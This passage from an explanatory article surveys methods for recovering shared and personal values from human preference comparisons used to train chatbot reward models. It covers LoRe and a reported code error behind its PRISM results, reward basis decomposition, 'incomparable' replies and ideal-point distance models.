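One such condition is that every value has at least one rater who cares about nothing else, just as some pixels may show only water. Those raters are then the corners of the triangle, so the researcher can read the values off the most extreme raters. But the researcher has to know that such raters exist. In the table, a researcher who assumed this would choose the first row, which is wrong because neither rater cared about only one value.

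With three or more values, a weaker condition can be enough. If the raters are spread widely enough, the smallest triangle that contains them all is the right one, even if nobody is at a corner. Finding the smallest shape is computationally hard, though, and when Abdolali and Gillis wrote, no fast algorithm was guaranteed to succeed.

Their own solution uses sparsity. A rater who ignores one of three values lies on a side of the triangle, and under some further conditions, three different raters on each side are enough to determine the triangle. Sparsity does not help with only two values, because ignoring one means caring only about the other. It would also be hard to tell a weight of zero from a small one after a few dozen noisy comparisons from a chatbot rater.

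All three conditions rely on non-negative weights, which may not suit chatbot raters. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva and colleagues report that Reddit users prefer answers with jokes and informal language, while raters in two other datasets prefer answers without them. A model with non-negative weights can represent both groups only by treating "jokes" and "no jokes" as two separate values.

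Value-specific labels don't require assumptions about the raters' weights. Suppose people also say which of two answers is warmer. Answer 2 is warmer than answer 1, so v₁ + v₂ cannot be warmth, because it ranks answer 1 first. The mixture 0.2v₁ + 0.8v₂ ranks them correctly, with scores of 1.4 for answer 1 and 1.8 for answer 2. But it fails when answer 1 is compared with a third answer that scores 1 on brevity and 1.4 on warmth. The third answer is warmer than answer 1, but its mixture score is 1.32, below answer 1's 1.4. With enough such labels for each value, the only tables R that remain are those that change the values' units.

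### Planted preferences and real raters

A personal reward model is useful only if raters' choices reflect personal preferences that the model can learn. Bose and colleagues tested their method, LoRe, in a simulation where most users closely followed one of ten existing reward models. LoRe predicted 94 per cent of their choices, compared with 86 per cent for a single score shared by all users. LoRe also seemed to work on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. It reportedly predicted 71 per cent of choices there, compared with 62.5 per cent for a shared score.

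The PRISM result depended on a formatting error in the released code. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found that the code formatted preferred answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could recognise the preferred answer by its punctuation. When they corrected the code, accuracy on new comparisons fell from about 98 to about 59 per cent, no better than the reward model that LoRe started from.

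In their own method, Eldagla and colleagues write each rater's weights as w_u = w̄ + δ_u, where w̄ is common to all raters and δ_u is the rater's departure from it. Weights can be negative, so nothing restricts R. The researchers therefore report only quantities that R cannot change, namely the shared preference Vw̄ and each rater's total preference V(w̄ + δ_u). The raters' choices depend only on the sum of w̄ and δ_u, so they don't determine how to split it. The method settles this by penalising large values of each part, and these penalties determine how much counts as shared.

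Two tests checked whether the method could find personal preferences. The first used 60 simulated raters who each liked a few of ten features and disliked a few others. The second used real PRISM answers, with opposite preferences planted in two groups of raters. The table compares predictions based on one preference for everyone with predictions based on each rater's own.

| Data | One preference for everyone | Personal preferences |
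|---|---|---|
| Simulated raters | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM, opposite preferences planted | 57% | 88% |
| PRISM, nothing planted | 57% | 54% |
| Community Alignment, new raters, 5 comparisons each | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| Community Alignment, new raters, 50 comparisons each | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Personal preferences greatly improved predictions when the researchers had planted them, but not otherwise. The Community Alignment dataset has 3,603 raters from five countries. They suit this test because, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), they followed their own opinions instead of an external rubric. Eldagla and colleagues used 200 raters with a median of 225 comparisons each. Their method predicted about 67 per cent of new choices, 3 percentage points more than the original reward model. Setting every δ_u to zero changed this by less than 0.1 points, so the improvement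 came from the shared preference. Personal preferences still added nothing when the researchers removed the penalty on δ_u or used only the 37 raters with at least 250 comparisons.

The null result is evidence against strong preferences of the kind the researchers planted, but it doesn't show that raters agree. The weakest preference planted in PRISM was half as large as the typical difference between two answers, and the method might miss a weaker one. The simulated raters may also have been an easy case. A single hidden value with positive and negative weights predicted 89 per cent of their choices, so they differed largely in how they weighed that one value. (LoRe predicted 51 per cent with one value, because its weights can't be negative and everyone therefore gets the same ranking.) Even with planted preferences, the method matched about half of the simulated raters to someone else's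 preference.

Some disagreement may also have gone undetected. PRISM has about a tenth as many comparisons per rater as the Community Alignment sample. That sample included only English conversations, which may have removed much of the disagreement between countries. All the embeddings came from one reward model trained to produce a single score, so the model may have discarded details that matter to some people and not to others.

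Movva and colleagues first learned describable differences between answers, such as the use of emoji, and then gave each rater personal weights on the subjective ones. These weights improved predictions on Community Alignment, the dataset where Eldagla and colleagues found no gain. Personal preferences may therefore exist in the data but be easier to find when the answers are described differently.

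### Naming what the model has learned

Even the shared preference is hard to put into words. Eldagla and colleagues asked a language model to write pairs of answers that differed in one respect, such as confidence, and used the average difference between the paired answers' embeddings as the direction for that concept. They scored how closely the shared preference matched each direction, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated. It matched 7 of 11 concepts better than chance, but no score exceeded 0.08.

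The concept directions depended on which language model wrote the examples. The average similarity between two models' directions was 0.67, and for repetition it was negative (−0.25). A researcher could therefore conclude either that raters like repetition or that they dislike it, depending on which model's examples were used. Comparing a concept with a single column of V would be even less meaningful, because a suitable R can produce any degree of match without changing a prediction.

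The numbers that represent a preference can also change when the preference stays the same. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 Community Alignment raters into two halves and fitted a shared preference to each, represented as a direction in 4,096 dimensions. The two directions had a similarity of only 0.37, yet their scores for new answers had a correlation of 0.92, and they predicted choices almost equally well. This is probably because the answers hardly differ along many of the dimensions, so the data barely constrain the fitted preference there.

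### Letting raters answer "incomparable"

The low-rank model learns several values from disagreement between people. Conflict within one person can also reveal several values, if the person is allowed to report it. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets people answer that the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equally good, or the two are incomparable.

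Suppose one chatbot answer is much briefer than another but much less warm, scoring 3 higher on brevity and 3 lower on warmth. Their totals are equal, so a rater who has to choose will pick each answer half the time, as they would with two nearly identical answers. But if the rater can also call a pair "incomparable" or "equally good", they will tend to use the first for the contrasting answers and the second for the nearly identical ones.

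In the model, the probability of each reply is proportional to eʰ. If the first answer leads by a on brevity and by b on warmth, then h is

- (a + b)/2 for "the first is better" and −(a + b)/2 for "the second is better"
- α for "equally good"
- γ|a − b|/√2 + β for "incomparable".

The numbers α and β describe how readily the rater gives the last two replies, and γ is the rater's sensitivity to conflict. The objectives have no separate weights, because a and b already include them.

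Ordinary choices reveal only a + b. The "incomparable" replies also reveal |a − b|, so the researcher can work out the two values for every pair, but not which is a and which is b. Drago and colleagues prove that if the answers vary enough and γ is fixed, two objectives are identified up to swapping their labels. One pair with a known difference in warmth would then be enough to tell which objective is warmth.

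Fixing γ is a real restriction, because doubling γ and halving every difference between a and b does not change the predicted replies. For example, 0.8v₁ + 0.2v₂ and 0.2v₁ + 0.8v₂ predict the same replies as the true objectives v₁ and v₂ if γ is 1.67 times as large. LoRe's restrictions on the weights did not exclude this same mixture.

With three or more objectives, the replies depend only on the sum of the leads and on how far the leads are from their average. Suppose the first answer leads by (3, 0, 0) on three objectives. Leads of (−1, 2, 2) would produce the same replies, because they also sum to 3 and their squared distances from the average of 1 also add up to 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. But with these leads the first answer is worse on the first objective and better on the other two, instead of better on the first and equal on the others. If we picture the leads as a point in space, the replies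 determine its position along the line where all three leads are equal and its distance from that line, but not its angle around the line. Infinitely many descriptions therefore fit the replies, since we can rotate the points for all pairs around the line by any shared angle.

The sum of the objectives is identified for any number of objectives, so a chatbot trained on it would still give the answers that the rater likes best overall. With two objectives, the model can also help when someone wants a different balance between them. If γ is not set too low, any answer that is best under some weighting of the learned objectives is also best under some weighting of the true ones.

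Drago and colleagues illustrate the model in a small simulated world, not with human raters. They assume that the researcher knows the number of objectives and that people reply "incomparable" because the objectives conflict. If someone gave that reply because they didn't understand the question, the objectives would appear to conflict more than they do.

### Shared distances and personal ideals

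Raters may also disagree about how much of a feature is best. One may want answers of 100 words and another of 250, although both care equally about length. *One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) gives each person an ideal point and assumes that people prefer options closer to it. The researcher has to learn both the ideal points and the distance metric, which everyone shares. Unlike in LoRe, the researcher knows which features describe the options.

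Considering only length, suppose an answer of x hundred words loses m(x − u)² points for a rater whose ideal length is u hundred words. The first rater says that 200 words are as good as 300, so u is 2.5, and that 200 words are better than 100 by 4 points. That difference is m × 1.5² − m × 0.5² = 2m, so m is 2. A second rater has the same m, so one comparison is enough to find that rater's u. If the second rater says that 100 words are better than 200 by 2 points, then 2(2 − u)² − 2(1 − u)² = 2, so u is 1.

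With d features, the metric contains D = d(d + 1)/2 numbers, one for each feature and one for each pair of features. Each of K raters adds d more for their ideal point. Canal and colleagues prove that identifying the metric and ideal points requires at least D + dK replies in total, at least d from each rater, and at least D + d + 1 different options. With 10 features and 100 raters, the minimum is 1,055 replies, or about 11 per rater, on at least 66 options. Sharing the metric across raters reduces the number of replies needed from each, since a researcher who studied one rater alone would need at least 65 from that person.

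These numbers are necessary but not always sufficient. Canal and colleagues also describe ways of choosing the pairs that guarantee a unique solution unless the options form a special pattern. In one such pattern, each rater's ideal is equally far from all the options, so the options tie and the replies can't be used to work out either the metric or the ideals. Similarly, if a feature has no effect on distance, nobody's ideal level of it can be found.

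The proof assumes that raters say exactly how much better one option is, like the people who gave exact trade-offs between salary and commuting. For ordinary choices, Canal and colleagues prove that the model can learn to predict well, and that it can recover the metric and ideals under further assumptions about the noise. The method also depends on the raters sharing a metric. If they do, the two raters above disagree about the right length but not about how much length matters. A model that gave each rater a single weight on length would miss this, and could make it look as if one values long answers and the other short ones.
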